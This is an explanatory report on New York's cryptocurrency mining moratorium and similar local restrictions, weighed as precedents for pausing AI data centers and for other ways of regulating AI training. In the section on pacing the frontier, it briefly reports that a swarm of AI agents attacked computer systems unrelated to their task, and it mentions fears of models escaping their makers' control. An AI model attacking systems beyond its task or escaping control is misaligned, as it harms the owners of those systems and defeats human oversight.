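# Cryptocurrency mining moratoria as precedents for restricting AI compute facilities

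## Mining, AI data centers and the powers states and towns hold over them

A moratorium is a temporary halt on permits or approvals, which a government usually imposes while it writes rules. From 2018 on, several American towns and utilities, and then New York State, used moratoria, bans and surcharges against cryptocurrency mines, which are sites full of computers that earn digital money and use a lot of electricity. New York's two-year moratorium of 2022 is the best-known case. In July 2026 the state's governor ordered a similar pause for large data centers, the buildings that house the computers behind artificial intelligence. The mining restrictions are the closest precedent for restricting AI computing, and they are old enough to have results. How well the comparison holds depends on how similar the two kinds of site are and which officials can stop each kind.

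### What a mine does, and why neighbors object

Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, records transactions in a public ledger called the blockchain instead of relying on a bank. Computers around the world each hold a copy, and new transactions join it in batches called blocks. Anyone may propose the next block, so a race decides whose block is added.

The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) explains how mining works. A miner gathers valid transactions into a block, adds an arbitrary number, and runs the result through a hash function, a formula that turns any data into a string of characters. The block counts only if that string begins with a required number of zeros. Miners have no shortcut for finding such a string, so they keep changing the number and trying again, trillions of times a second on a single machine. The first to find a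 valid string announces it, others check it almost at once, and the winner collects newly issued coins plus any fees. The award has been 3.125 bitcoin since April 2024, worth about $222,000 at the early March 2026 price.

Proof-of-work miners earn cryptocurrency by running specialized computers that compete to solve puzzles which validate transactions. The method uses a lot of energy by design, so that anyone trying to rewrite the ledger would have to spend heavily on machines and power to out-compute the honest miners. Some other cryptocurrencies work without it. Ethereum, the second largest, switched in September 2022 to a method in which participants put up coins as a deposit, and outside analyses have supported its developers' forecast of a 99.5% cut in energy use. New York's legislators could therefore target proof-of-work itself. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the environmental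 conservation law* (2021), the text of the 2022 moratorium, defines mining by its algorithm, in which competitors complete new blocks and harder puzzles require more energy per block. Training AI models falls outside that definition, however much power it uses.

Bitcoin miners want cheap electricity because the reward for mining is the same in every country, so a miner who pays less for power keeps more of it. Adding machines to the network does not produce more coins, because Bitcoin's software makes the puzzle harder as machines join so that a block still appears about every ten minutes. More efficient machines have not reduced the network's electricity use either. The White House's *Climate and Energy Implications of Crypto-Assets in the United States* (2022) estimated that the energy mining hardware used per calculation fell by about 85% between August 2016 and July 2022, while the network's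 electricity use rose by 2,000%.

Miners therefore rushed early to upstate New York, where they found cheap hydropower on the St. Lawrence River and cold air that cut the cost of cooling. Little ties a mine to its location, because it has no local customers and its product leaves over the internet. When China's government banned cryptocurrency transactions in 2021, many miners left for other countries, and the American share of Bitcoin mining rose from 4.5% in January 2020 to 37.8% in January 2022. The White House report also warned that a mine could move out and leave the remaining customers to pay for the grid upgrades that the utility built for it.

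The noise from mines comes from their cooling systems. The Texas Tribune (2025) described a mine in Hood County, Texas, outside Fort Worth, with nearly 60,000 computers in containers and thousands of fans blowing day and night, less than 100 yards from the nearest mobile homes. The noise level is disputed. Residents' meters read just under the state limit of 85 decibels, roughly the volume of a food blender. A county-funded study found about 60 decibels close to the site and 35 to 53 in neighborhoods within a mile, but the firm that took the readings could not confirm that the mine was running normally at the time. The owner, MARA Holdings, has built a 24-foot wall and replaced two-thirds of the fans with liquid cooling, but neighbors say these changes have done little.

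Mines also employ few people, since the machines need little beyond power, cooling and repair. *When cryptomining comes to town* (Benetton, Compiani and Morse, 2023), an economic study of upstate New York, describes them as "essentially warehouses full of specialized computers" whose owners usually live elsewhere. It quotes a city commissioner in Missoula, Montana, who complained that one plant with 19 workers used energy equal to a third of the county's residential consumption. Carol Haines, an executive at the digital infrastructure company Core Scientific, put mining employment in Texas at 12,000 in 2024, but Texas has more mining than anywhere else in the world, so the statewide total is of little use to a county considering a single mine. The New York study found that towns collected more tax, but that households and small businesses lost far more through higher electricity bills.

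Grid operators see one advantage in cryptocurrency mining, because a miner who switches off loses only the income from those hours. During a Texas heat emergency on July 11, 2022, miners reportedly cut their power use by about a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) at the grid operator's request.

### What an AI data center does

A data center is a building that houses servers, which are computers that store, process and send data for other computers, along with the equipment that powers and cools them. In *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, another Congressional Research Service report, Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt (2026) describe a "hyperscale" site as having at least 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet; some cover a million square feet or more. In AI data centers, chips that perform many calculations in parallel do most of the computing. These are either graphics processing units (GPUs) or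 custom designs such as Google's tensor processing units.

The chips do two jobs, training and inference. Training creates or improves an AI model by running large amounts of data through it. Inference uses a finished model to answer questions or generate text and images. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) assume that training servers work at about 80% of their computing capability on average, and that inference servers will work at about 20% in 2030, because inference rises and falls with demand from users who expect quick replies. These are modeling assumptions, and the team also ran its projection with inference at 30%, but training servers are much busier in either case. A training run is a heavy, steady load with no user waiting for a reply, which makes it more like cryptocurrency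 mining than inference is. An AI training facility is a data center that its operator uses for training, but the operator can switch it to inference because GPUs can do both.

Data centers now use much more electricity than cryptocurrency mines. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers, excluding mines, used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7% of the national total, and project 521 to 843 terawatt-hours for 2030. (One terawatt-hour powers about 93,000 average American homes for a year.) The federal Energy Information Administration's best estimate for mines in 2023 was 70 terawatt-hours.

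Cryptocurrency mines and AI data centers both need land, a large grid connection and a way to remove heat. Lawson and colleagues report that a typical data center uses roughly half its electricity for computing equipment and about 40% for cooling. Federal researchers assume a smaller share for mines, where cooling and other overhead add only 10% to 20% to the power the mining machines draw. The grid connection is the hardest of the three to get, because power plants and lines usually take several years longer to build than a data center. A mine that already has a connection is therefore valuable to AI developers, who would otherwise have to wait for one.

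A mine's computers are of no use to an AI developer because their application-specific chips do only one kind of calculation. Fan-cooled containers are also poorly suited to AI hardware, which manufacturers now sell in dense racks; one Nvidia design packs 72 GPUs into 18 servers that share power and cooling. A miner can shut down its machines without cutting off customers, whereas Google has said that it can adjust its data centers' power use only so far because Search, Maps and hospitals' cloud services must stay up. Data centers typically keep backup generators for the same reason. AI training falls between the two, since a company can pause a run without cutting off users but leaves very expensive chips idle.

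### Three powers below the federal level

The federal government regulates wholesale power sales and interstate transmission, but the Federal Power Act reserves most authority over siting and permitting power plants to the states, and state or local regulators approve retail electricity rates. Because a data center or cryptocurrency mine sits on one plot, state and local officials usually issue the permits for its on-site energy equipment too. These officials have three powers over such facilities.

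State agencies issue environmental permits, many of them under federal statutes such as the Clean Air Act. One is the Title V permit, an operating permit that large polluters must renew every five years. In 2022, New York's Department of Environmental Conservation denied a Title V permit to Greenidge Generation, a fossil-fuel power plant with a mine on site, on the ground that mining there was inconsistent with the state's climate goals. *New York State Denies Air Pollution Permit*, a statement from the environmental law group Earthjustice, welcomed the decision as a precedent.

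A state can use air permits to restrict only facilities that burn fuel. Most mines and data centers buy power from the local utility, so the emissions happen at a plant that holds its own permit. The exception is behind-the-meter power, which a site generates for its own use. New York's 2022 law covered only mines that ran on behind-the-meter fossil fuel. The same limit applies to AI data centers, though it may matter less each year. Lawson and colleagues cite an industry analysis in which a quarter of planned data center capacity would use behind-the-meter sources, though barely 2% of those sources were running by mid-2026. Backup generators can also need air permits.

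Towns, cities and some counties control what an owner may put on a piece of land through zoning and building approval. Plattsburgh, a small city in New York near the Canadian border, was the first in the country to halt new commercial mines, according to American City & County's *Upstate New York city becomes first to place moratorium*. Davies (2018) reported in *Bitcoin Mining Was Just Banned in a Small Town* that the council wanted time to adopt land-use and zoning rules. Local power varies a good deal by state. Texas counties cannot set noise limits, so neighbors of a mine in Hood County campaigned in 2025 to turn their two square miles into a city.

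The last power belongs to the electric utility and its regulator. A utility with a local monopoly must generally serve whoever asks, at rates the regulator has approved, but it can make a new customer wait until the grid can carry the extra demand. It can also write a separate tariff, the published rates and conditions for one class of customers. The public utility district of Grant County, Washington, for example, created a rate class for miners to recover the added cost of supplying them. Regulators now use the term "large-load customers" for users whose demand is big enough to require their own rates, contract terms or grid upgrades, and both mines and AI data centers can qualify.

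How much a moratorium stops depends on the kind of approval it covers. Officials may refuse a discretionary permit, or grant it with conditions, after weighing the project's effects. They must issue a ministerial permit if the application meets the written requirements, as with a routine building permit for a design that satisfies the code. New York's 2026 data center order, Executive Order 62, directs the Department of Environmental Conservation to withhold discretionary approvals (Kosek and Lee 2026, *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*).

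The end date can also be open-ended. Governor Kathy Hochul has spoken of about a year, but according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), another law firm's reading, the order has no fixed deadline and lasts until the state completes a generic environmental impact statement. This is New York's formal study of the effects of a whole class of projects instead of one site. The 2022 mining law also required one.

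The order applies to electric loads of 50 megawatts or more. By the Texas comptroller's conversion for mines, 50 megawatts would supply about 12,500 homes.

### Timeline, 2018 to 2026

The Congressional Research Service gives the dates of most of the mining events. Arnold & Porter's *Cryptic No More* (2025) gives the length of the state moratorium, and Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) reports the two events of 2026.

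- March 15, 2018: Plattsburgh's council votes for an 18-month moratorium on new commercial mines.
- March 15, 2018: New York's utility regulator lets municipal utilities charge mines higher rates.
- March 2019: Plattsburgh lifts its moratorium about six months early.
- 2021: China bans cryptocurrency transactions, and many miners move abroad.
- June 2022: New York denies the Greenidge plant's Title V air permit.
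- November 2022: New York's two-year mining moratorium begins; it ends in November 2024.
- March 1, 2024: The Energy Information Administration withdraws its emergency survey of mines after legal action.
- July 16, 2024: North Tonawanda, New York, adopts a two-year moratorium on mines and data processing centers.
- May 2025: New York publishes a draft of its impact study on mining.
- June 4, 2026: New York's legislature passes a one-year permit moratorium for data centers of 20 megawatts or more.
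- July 14, 2026: Governor Hochul signs Executive Order 62, the first statewide freeze on large data centers.

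## Four views of what the mining restrictions show

New York paused cryptocurrency mines in 2022 and large data centers in 2026, and many of the same arguments have been made about both. Some people think a pause prevents harm while officials write rules. Mining companies and business groups think it punishes a lawful trade and sends the jobs to another state. Some utilities and regulators would rather charge big users what they cost. Many of the people most worried about AI doubt that rules about electricity and noise can do much about AI. Some people and groups support more than one approach. Anna Kelles, the state Assemblymember who sponsored the mining moratorium, also proposed a tax on mining, and Earthjustice wants both a pause on data centers and special rates for them.

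### A pause gives officials time to write rules

New York had 40 retired power plants, Kelles said in an interview, City & State's *Assembly Member Anna Kelles talks about how the cryptomining moratorium victory came* (2022). Once Greenidge Generation had shown that a mining company could buy one and make its own power, doing the same was an obvious move for others. A plant in North Tonawanda, near Niagara Falls, was already seeking a state certificate to do so. Each reopened plant would add emissions immediately, and state law requires net-zero emissions by 2050. Kelles feared that mining would spread "like wildfire" through the idle plants before anyone knew whether the state could still meet that target.

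She presented the law as a small restriction. Existing mines kept running and miners on renewable power faced no pause, so she called it "ridiculous" to say that the state was turning a young industry away. She argued that the law would instead give miners a reason to build their own clean power. She told City & State (2023) that she was "neutral about cryptocurrency." While the bill was still gathering votes, she pointed out in New York State Assembly's *Bitcoin Mining Moratorium Bill Picks Up Momentum as DEC Raises Doubts* that other ways of validating transactions use a tiny fraction of the energy, which would let New York have the industry without the mines.

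Kelles treats the pause and the impact study as parts of one plan. The pause keeps new plants from opening while the Department of Environmental Conservation measures what mining does to air, water and the grid, publishes a draft and takes public comment, so that whatever the legislature did after two years would be "data driven, not rhetoric." The plan depends on the agency finishing before the pause ends. Earthjustice was still demanding the study a month before the moratorium ran out, in *New York State Cryptomining Moratorium Expires in One Month*, which said that mining in New York used enough electricity for about 971,060 homes.

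Environmental groups were more certain of the answer than Kelles was. Liz Moran, a policy advocate at Earthjustice, said in 2022 that the law "should set the standard for every other state" that miners were entering, and that she was confident the study would confirm that mining threatened the climate. Earthjustice and the Sierra Club estimated that Bitcoin mining in the United States had emitted 27.4 million tons of carbon dioxide in one year, as much as 6 million cars. The Environmental Working Group (EWG, 2022) also welcomed the law, and Scott Faber of the group called proof-of-work currencies "wasteful by design."

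Local councils usually give a plainer reason, which is that their zoning codes do not mention mines and they want to write a rule before someone builds one. Commissioners in Buncombe County, North Carolina, asked for a year to study the industry and "craft standards for the newly-defined use," according to an opponent writing in Digital Money Box's *With Rushed Moratorium On Bitcoin Mining, North Carolina County Stifles Innovation*. Plattsburgh's council gave much the same reason in 2018. Timing matters because developers who hold permits, or spend heavily in reliance on them, gain vested rights, which legally protect them from new rules. A rule written after a permit is issued may therefore bind only later applicants.

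Some evidence suggests that restrictions work better when adopted early. According to *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (2026), local governments in 445 counties adopted 603 restrictions on data centers between January 2017 and October 2026, 534 of them in 2026. Councils were most likely to act in the first six months after a developer announced a project, and restrictions adopted then were the most effective at halting construction. Part of the difference may be that developers have spent less at that stage and can abandon a project more easily.

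Governor Kathy Hochul defended New York's 2026 pause on similar grounds, saying state agencies needed time to prepare for the water and energy that large data centers use because "progress shouldn't arrive at a higher utility bill." Hughes and Chayes (2026), in *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York*, also quote supporters who thought the pause too weak. Laura Shindell of Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, noted that the order exempts smaller data centers that residents have fought. The legislature's bill has a lower threshold. In early December it had not yet reached the governor, and Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*, reported that upstate residents and environmental advocates were pressing her to sign it.

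The proposal that goes furthest is a federal bill to stop the construction of AI data centers nationwide, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced on March 25, 2026. Its purpose, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's office, is to slow AI development and "give democracy a chance to catch up." Sanders wants time to govern the technology inside the buildings, a much larger aim than Kelles's, which was to find out what mines did to the climate.

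The draft text, U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would cover any site used to develop or run AI models at scale. It would also cover any site above 20 megawatts whose equipment has certain features: at least 20 kilowatts of power to a single server rack, or liquid cooling of the hardware. No such site could start, continue or upgrade construction until Congress passed laws that

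- require federal approval of AI products before their release;
- share the economic gains with workers and prevent AI from displacing them;
- keep new data centers from raising electricity bills or harming the environment, give affected communities the power to reject them, and deny them subsidies.

One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium, so it has no set end date. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas and inspect sites. Another clause would ban exports of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws, so that companies could not simply build abroad.

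Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors, all Democrats (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). When the sponsors announced the bill, Portuondo and Davidson's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez to unveil data center moratorium bill* (2026) judged it unlikely to advance in the current Congress. By July, though, Guggenheim's *AI's Economic Reckoning* (2026) described the idea as "going mainstream" among House Democrats. Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027. Bills lapse at the end of a Congress, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs, and President Trump could still veto it.

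### A pause singles out a lawful business

Mining companies did not accept that the New York law was narrow. The Digital Chamber, a trade group then called the Chamber of Digital Commerce, said in a statement on its website that it could not support legislation meant to "destroy lawful mining activity." It urged Hochul to veto the bill, arguing that many industries burn fuel and use electricity and that the state "should not single out" one that the group described as a leader in sustainability. It also warned that the state would lose union jobs and that other states might copy a bad precedent.

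Some of the group's evidence is weak. It cited an estimate by the Bitcoin Mining Council, an industry body, that sustainable sources supply 58.5% of the electricity miners use worldwide. A global average has little bearing on a law that applied only to mines powered by fossil fuel generation on site. The Digital Chamber's better argument is that miners can cut their demand within minutes when other customers need the power, "unlike data centers, cloud service providers, and manufacturing facilities." Texas miners did roughly this in the heat emergency of July 2022. The argument is awkward to use in defense of data centers in 2026, since it implies that a data center burdens the grid more than a mine of the same size.

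The trade groups also predicted that mines would leave. Kristin Smith, who ran the Blockchain Association, another lobbying group, warned in Blockworks' *New York Passes Bill Restricting Carbon-fueled Crypto Mining Operations* that the law could send "hundreds of good paying jobs to neighboring states." New York would be the only state with a moratorium while others were studying the industry or trying to attract it. If the mines moved, the state would lose payroll and tax revenue, and Bitcoin would use no less electricity.

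The Digital Chamber has since set up the Digital Power Network to lobby for miners on energy policy. By the chamber's count, the network's members run more than half of the computing power used in U.S. Bitcoin mining. In *Representing Over 50% of U.S. Bitcoin Hash Rate*, the chamber's founder, Perianne Boring, called mining "both an energy and national security matter."

Construction unions, especially the electrical workers' union, also supported mining in closed power plants because they expected thousands of jobs upstate, according to Digital Money Box's *New York State Slings Another Arrow At Bitcoin Mining*, a piece sympathetic to the industry. But Kelles said that small-business owners who had suffered from large mines organized in favor of her bill in 2022, and that the governor's staff asked for documentation of who they were. She thought their support weakened the claim that the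 law was bad for business.

Opponents of the moratorium wanted to study the industry without stopping it. Mellins (2022) reported in *Environmental Hazard or Economic Boon?* that miners backed a competing proposal in the 2022 session. The legislature also passed a bill by Assemblymember Clyde Vanel to study cryptocurrency without a moratorium, by 122 votes to 25 in the Assembly and 61 to 2 in the Senate. The margins suggest that legislators disagreed much less about studying the industry than about halting it in the meantime.

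The opponent of Buncombe County's pause on bitcoin mines called a moratorium "a drastic restriction on property rights" and argued that the commissioners did not need a year to define a bitcoin mine, because a mine is a kind of data center. If that is right, a town could apply its existing rules to mines, but it would have to explain treating them more harshly than other data centers.

Business groups and builders made the same case against the data center pause in 2026. "The global race for artificial intelligence will not pause for New York," said Stacey Sikes, head of the Long Island Association, a business group. Mark McManus, president of the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, complained that Hochul was "taking her ball and going home" instead of setting guardrails and letting people build. Ed Ra, the Republican leader in the state Assembly, agreed with being deliberate but said that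 the state's environmental reviews already made the process slow and expensive.

Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued in *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Add Up* that the Sanders bill rests on fears about AI safety, household bills and jobs, and that none of these, pursued in good faith, leads to a halt in construction. Omaar thinks the sponsors chose the moratorium first and gathered the worries afterward.

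### Charge large users what they cost

Utilities spend most of the money in a power grid before anyone uses the power. For example, a utility might build a $60 million line and substation for one new customer and plan to recover the cost over 30 years. If the customer leaves after five, $50 million is still unpaid, ignoring interest, and the utility will try to collect it from its other customers. With 50,000 households on the system, that comes to $1,000 each. The same thing happens on a larger scale when a utility builds for a data center that never opens.

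People who favor pricing think this is the real injury. They would require large customers to pay for what the utility builds on their behalf, then let those customers build whatever they like. The special rates for mines in New York and in Grant County, Washington, gave regulators early practice with this approach.

Ohio has since applied the idea to data centers. According to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its Public Utilities Commission's data center tariff reduces the risk of other customers paying for speculative projects. Economists support this kind of pricing on the general principle that prices should reflect marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit, and should also allow for harm to third parties and for who ends up paying. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) applies the principle to AI and makes pricing reform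 central to managing data centers.

A tax can achieve some of the same goals where a tariff cannot. Kelles and Liz Krueger, a state senator, proposed an excise tax on mining so that the heaviest users "finally pay their fair share," as Kelles put it in the New York State Assembly's *Krueger, Kelles Introduce Legislation to Establish Cryptocurrency Mining Excise Tax*. The revenue would go to programs that help households with their energy bills. A tariff recovers the utility's costs, whereas this tax would also charge miners for pollution, which utilities do not record as a cost.

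Neither instrument would necessarily reduce the number of facilities. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* concedes that taxation may leave the number of data centers unchanged while pushing companies toward equipment that uses less energy and water. That is acceptable for someone worried about household bills, but it does much less for a resident who lives beside the cooling fans.

New York's 2026 order combines pricing with a pause on new projects. Data centers will have to generate their own power or pay a premium to use the grid. Earthjustice (2026) welcomed the order but called it "just a start" and asked the state's Public Service Commission to create a rate class for large loads, noting that one in four New Yorkers already cannot afford their energy bills. The two policies can work in sequence, because the commission needs time to write such a rate and a pause keeps new projects from signing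 up under the old one. Those who want pricing alone would skip the pause and accept some projects under the old rate until the new one is ready.

### Regulate AI training, not the building

New York's law restricted cryptocurrency mining by targeting power plant emissions. That made sense for a climate policy because the emissions were the harm. For someone who fears that an AI model will help build a weapon or escape its makers' control, emissions and megawatts are at best a rough proxy for the danger.

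Nat Purser, a policy advocate at the technology policy group Public Knowledge, developed this objection to the Sanders bill in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*. Purser shares many of Sanders's worries about AI but argues that a data center moratorium means "regulating buildings, in order to constrain compute, in order to pause capabilities," and can fail at each step. Nuclear weapons programs depend on rare materials that governments can control, but a data center needs land, electricity, cooling, fiber and chips, and only the most advanced chips are hard to get. When Singapore paused new data centers between 2019 and 2022, Microsoft, Google and Amazon committed billions of dollars to sites in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

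Purser also thinks the bill covers too much. Ordinary cloud data centers also use dense racks and liquid cooling, and AI made up only about a quarter of data center work in 2025. Streaming and online banking could fall under a rule meant for AI. Purser would have Congress tighten chip export controls, protect whistleblowers, and fund a safety institute with power to test the most advanced models.

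*Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the bill would gain little time even if it passed. Existing data centers would keep running, and companies would spend their money on better research or on power plants to use once the ban ended. A full year's freeze might delay the most capable models by only a few months. Worse, it might lead the public to associate AI safety with left-wing politics and with complaints about water use that the writer finds weak. The post instead supports a treaty against building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, with international inspectors visiting data centers to check what the computers do.

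Some on the left also think a pause is the wrong tool, but for different reasons. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) argues that a moratorium is a tempting shortcut that will not produce democratic control of AI. *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, from the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization, takes a related position but accepts that the public's concern about rates and water is genuine.

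Employees of leading AI companies have also asked for limits, though not on construction. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 of them signed in July 2026, says that the companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, it asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. One signatory commented, "This works only if it is done internationally." The statement acknowledges that the world today "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do this. Supporters of facility pauses can reply that governments can already limit construction through building permits.

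A week later, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defined pacing the frontier as moderating when AIs above a given level of capability are created within a given jurisdiction. Because the threshold is based on what the model can do, it would apply to a modest data center training a dangerous model but not to a large one running weak models.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the most detailed proposals of this kind from inside the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued in September that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling stronger ones. Since then, he wrote, AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He said an extra year or two would now be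 useful because researchers have models worth studying, but that pacing "does not mean halting model training."

The November essay turned this into five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and would report serious incidents.
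2. Government agencies or licensed outside bodies would test the models, and the government could block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access.
4. A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself with no human involvement. It might take the form of a waiting period before a much stronger model could help build its successors.
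5. Legislation would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei has in mind a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Parekh (2026) notes in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period for itself and has postponed training its next model from November to January. A rule like this restricts what a company does with computers it already owns, while a construction ban limits only how many more it can add.

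Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable," because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because the benefits are large. Sanders, by contrast, cites Amodei in support of a pause. The Senate bill's findings quote him as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too. The two positions are compatible because the earlier remark depended on other countries acting, a condition that a national construction ban would not meet. Amodei also runs a company that needs more computing power, and a ban would hurt it much more than a waiting period. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, but hardly argues for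 it.

### The facts in dispute

This disagreement is partly about values, such as how to weigh a town's quiet or lower electricity bills against jobs, but much of it is about facts. The mining restrictions have been in place long enough to test some of the factual claims.

- Did the restrictions stop anything that would otherwise have happened? Kelles's argument needs power plants that would have reopened and did not. If the market would have kept them shut anyway, the pause achieved less than it seems, and higher rates might have done as much.
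- Can a state or town halt one kind of business lawfully? Opponents in Buncombe County thought a moratorium needed strong justification, and developers with permits in hand may have rights that a pause cannot touch.
- Do operators get around the rules? Smith expected mines to cross the state line, and Purser expects data centers to do the same. An operator might also stay put and call the site something else.
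- Do restrictions last once an industry organizes against them? The LessWrong post predicts that AI companies would get a federal ban repealed even if it passed.
- Can officials tell who is running what, and where? Brookings notes that estimates of data centers' impact vary widely because analysts cannot see the companies' own figures. The Sanders bill includes subpoenas and inspections, which an ordinary zoning office does not have.
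- Would a rule about megawatts, fuel or noise catch the training of a dangerous model? Amodei and the *Pacing the Frontier* signatories want rules tied to the models and the research. Sanders is betting that the building is close enough.

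## Did New York's mining moratorium stop what it was aimed at?

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's mining moratorium in November 2022, Greenidge Generation was already mining at its gas-fired plant on Seneca Lake, and a second such mine was on the way in North Tonawanda. Both mined during the two-year pause and outlasted it. The law may have kept other companies from copying them, but the evidence is weak because mining was already a poor business when the pause began. The Climate Leadership and Community Protection Act of 2019 (the Climate Act), a broader law, put more pressure on the two plants, but it worked slowly and has not closed either of them.

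### What the law covered

The moratorium is Chapter 628 of the laws of 2022, and its main part is section 19-0331 of the Environmental Conservation Law. For two years, the Department of Environmental Conservation could not issue a new air permit to a power plant that burned a carbon-based fuel and supplied behind-the-meter electricity to a proof-of-work mine. The rule covered any plant that supplied a mine "in whole or in part," so selling some of the power to the public grid did not exempt a plant.

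The rule for renewals was looser. The department had to reject a renewal only if it would let the mine use more electricity, so a plant that wanted to keep mining at the same rate could renew as usual. Under section 7 of the act, both rules applied only to applications filed after the law took effect, which mattered a great deal to Greenidge.

Mines that bought electricity from a utility could keep operating and expand, regardless of size. According to the American Public Power Association, a trade group for municipal utilities, Hochul wrote in her signing memorandum that the exemption for hydropower and similar sources "would permit growth and business development in this industry."

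| Situation between November 2022 and November 2024 | Effect of the moratorium |
|---|---|
| The owner of an idle fossil-fuel plant seeks a new permit in order to power a mine | The department must refuse |
| A fossil-fuel plant with a mine applies to renew and would use more power for mining | The department must refuse |
| The same plant applies to renew with no increase | None |
| The plant applied before November 22, 2022 | None |
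| A plant with a permit in force starts mining | None, unless it needs a new permit |
| The mine runs on hydropower or another carbon-free source | None |
| The mine buys its power from the grid | None |

### Which mines it could have reached

Greenidge had applied to renew its air permit on March 5, 2021, about 20 months before the law took effect, and knew that this exempted it from the moratorium. WENY's local television report *New York to Become First State in the Nation to Limit Cryptocurrency* says that Greenidge issued a statement quoting section 7 when the bill passed the legislature in June 2022.

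Anna Kelles, the bill's sponsor, also did not expect the moratorium to close the Greenidge plant. In WRVO's *NY advocates applaud first crypto mining moratorium in the U.S* (2022), a public radio story from the week after the signing, she said the state still had to shut down existing mines, and she wanted it to "fight against the air permit appeal by Greenidge" and deny the plant a water permit. So it would be unfair to call the moratorium a failure because Greenidge stayed open.

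Digihost, a mining company, completed its purchase of the Fortistar gas plant in North Tonawanda in early 2023, a few months into the moratorium on fossil-fueled mining. By Earthjustice's account, it switched the plant to mining at about the same time. The plant already had an air permit, and the law restricted the issuing of permits, not what an owner did with electricity generated under an existing one. Greenidge had started mining in the same way in 2019, under a permit the department had issued for a plant selling power to the grid.

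The law was well suited to stopping miners from reopening idle plants, which had worried Kelles most. An owner who closes a plant may give up its air permit, as the former owner of the Greenidge site did in 2012, and a buyer who wants to reopen it must then apply for a new one. The moratorium would have blocked a company from repeating Greenidge's plan at such a site.

*New York's cryptomining law spotlights industry's massive energy use, greenhouse gas emissions* (2022), a report on a Finger Lakes news site, called new copycats "highly unlikely" in that November's dismal market, with or without a moratorium. The reporter thought the law's other main provision, an environmental study of the whole industry, could prove far more consequential.

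### The study arrived after the moratorium ended

Chapter 628 ordered the department to write a generic environmental impact statement on proof-of-work mining. The statement had to cover ten subjects, including the number and location of mines, the fuel used to generate their electricity, and their water use, health effects, and economic costs and benefits. The department had one year to publish the final version. Within that year it had to take public comment on a draft for 120 days and hold hearings in eight regions of the state, which left roughly eight months for the other work.

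The final study was due on November 22, 2023, but the New York State Department of Environmental Conservation was still taking comments on the draft scope, a plan of what the study would cover, until February 9, 2024, according to a department notice. The department announced the final scope in April (New York State Department of Environmental Conservation, 2024). The moratorium expired on November 22, 2024, before the department had produced a draft of the study. The draft appeared in May 2025, and the public had until late September to comment.

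Reinvent Albany (2025), a watchdog group that follows New York's state government, reported that Earthjustice and 27 other organizations urged the department that autumn to finish the study. As of early December 2026, three years after the deadline, there was no sign that it had.

The draft provides only part of what the legislature asked for. According to Arnold & Porter's summary, the department identified 11 mining operations with relevant public information. Mines do not have to report their electricity demand, so the department could not confirm that all 11 used proof-of-work. It assumed that they did and that they all ran at full capacity. On those assumptions, the 11 emit about 3 million metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year (other greenhouse gases are converted into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect). That is about 1.2% of the emissions that state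 regulations allow for 2030.

The estimate of 3 million tons could be too high, because few mines run at full capacity all year, or too low, because the department may have missed some mines. The draft also assumes that emissions from grid-connected mines will fall as the state moves to 70% renewable electricity by 2030, but New York has acknowledged that it may miss its projections.

Greenidge and Digihost were the only mines widely known to generate their own power from gas. If both are among the 11, the other nine presumably draw on the grid and could have expanded freely throughout the moratorium.

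The department listed policy options without choosing among them. The state or local governments could discourage or ban mining through legislation or business licenses. They could instead require mines to disclose their energy sources and emissions, use only zero-emission power, reuse waste heat, or cut demand when the grid is short of power. The department added that the study would inform the environmental review of each site but could not replace it.

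Kelles had planned for the study to come before the decision, but the law ended the pause on a fixed date whether or not the study was ready, and it set no penalty for a late study.

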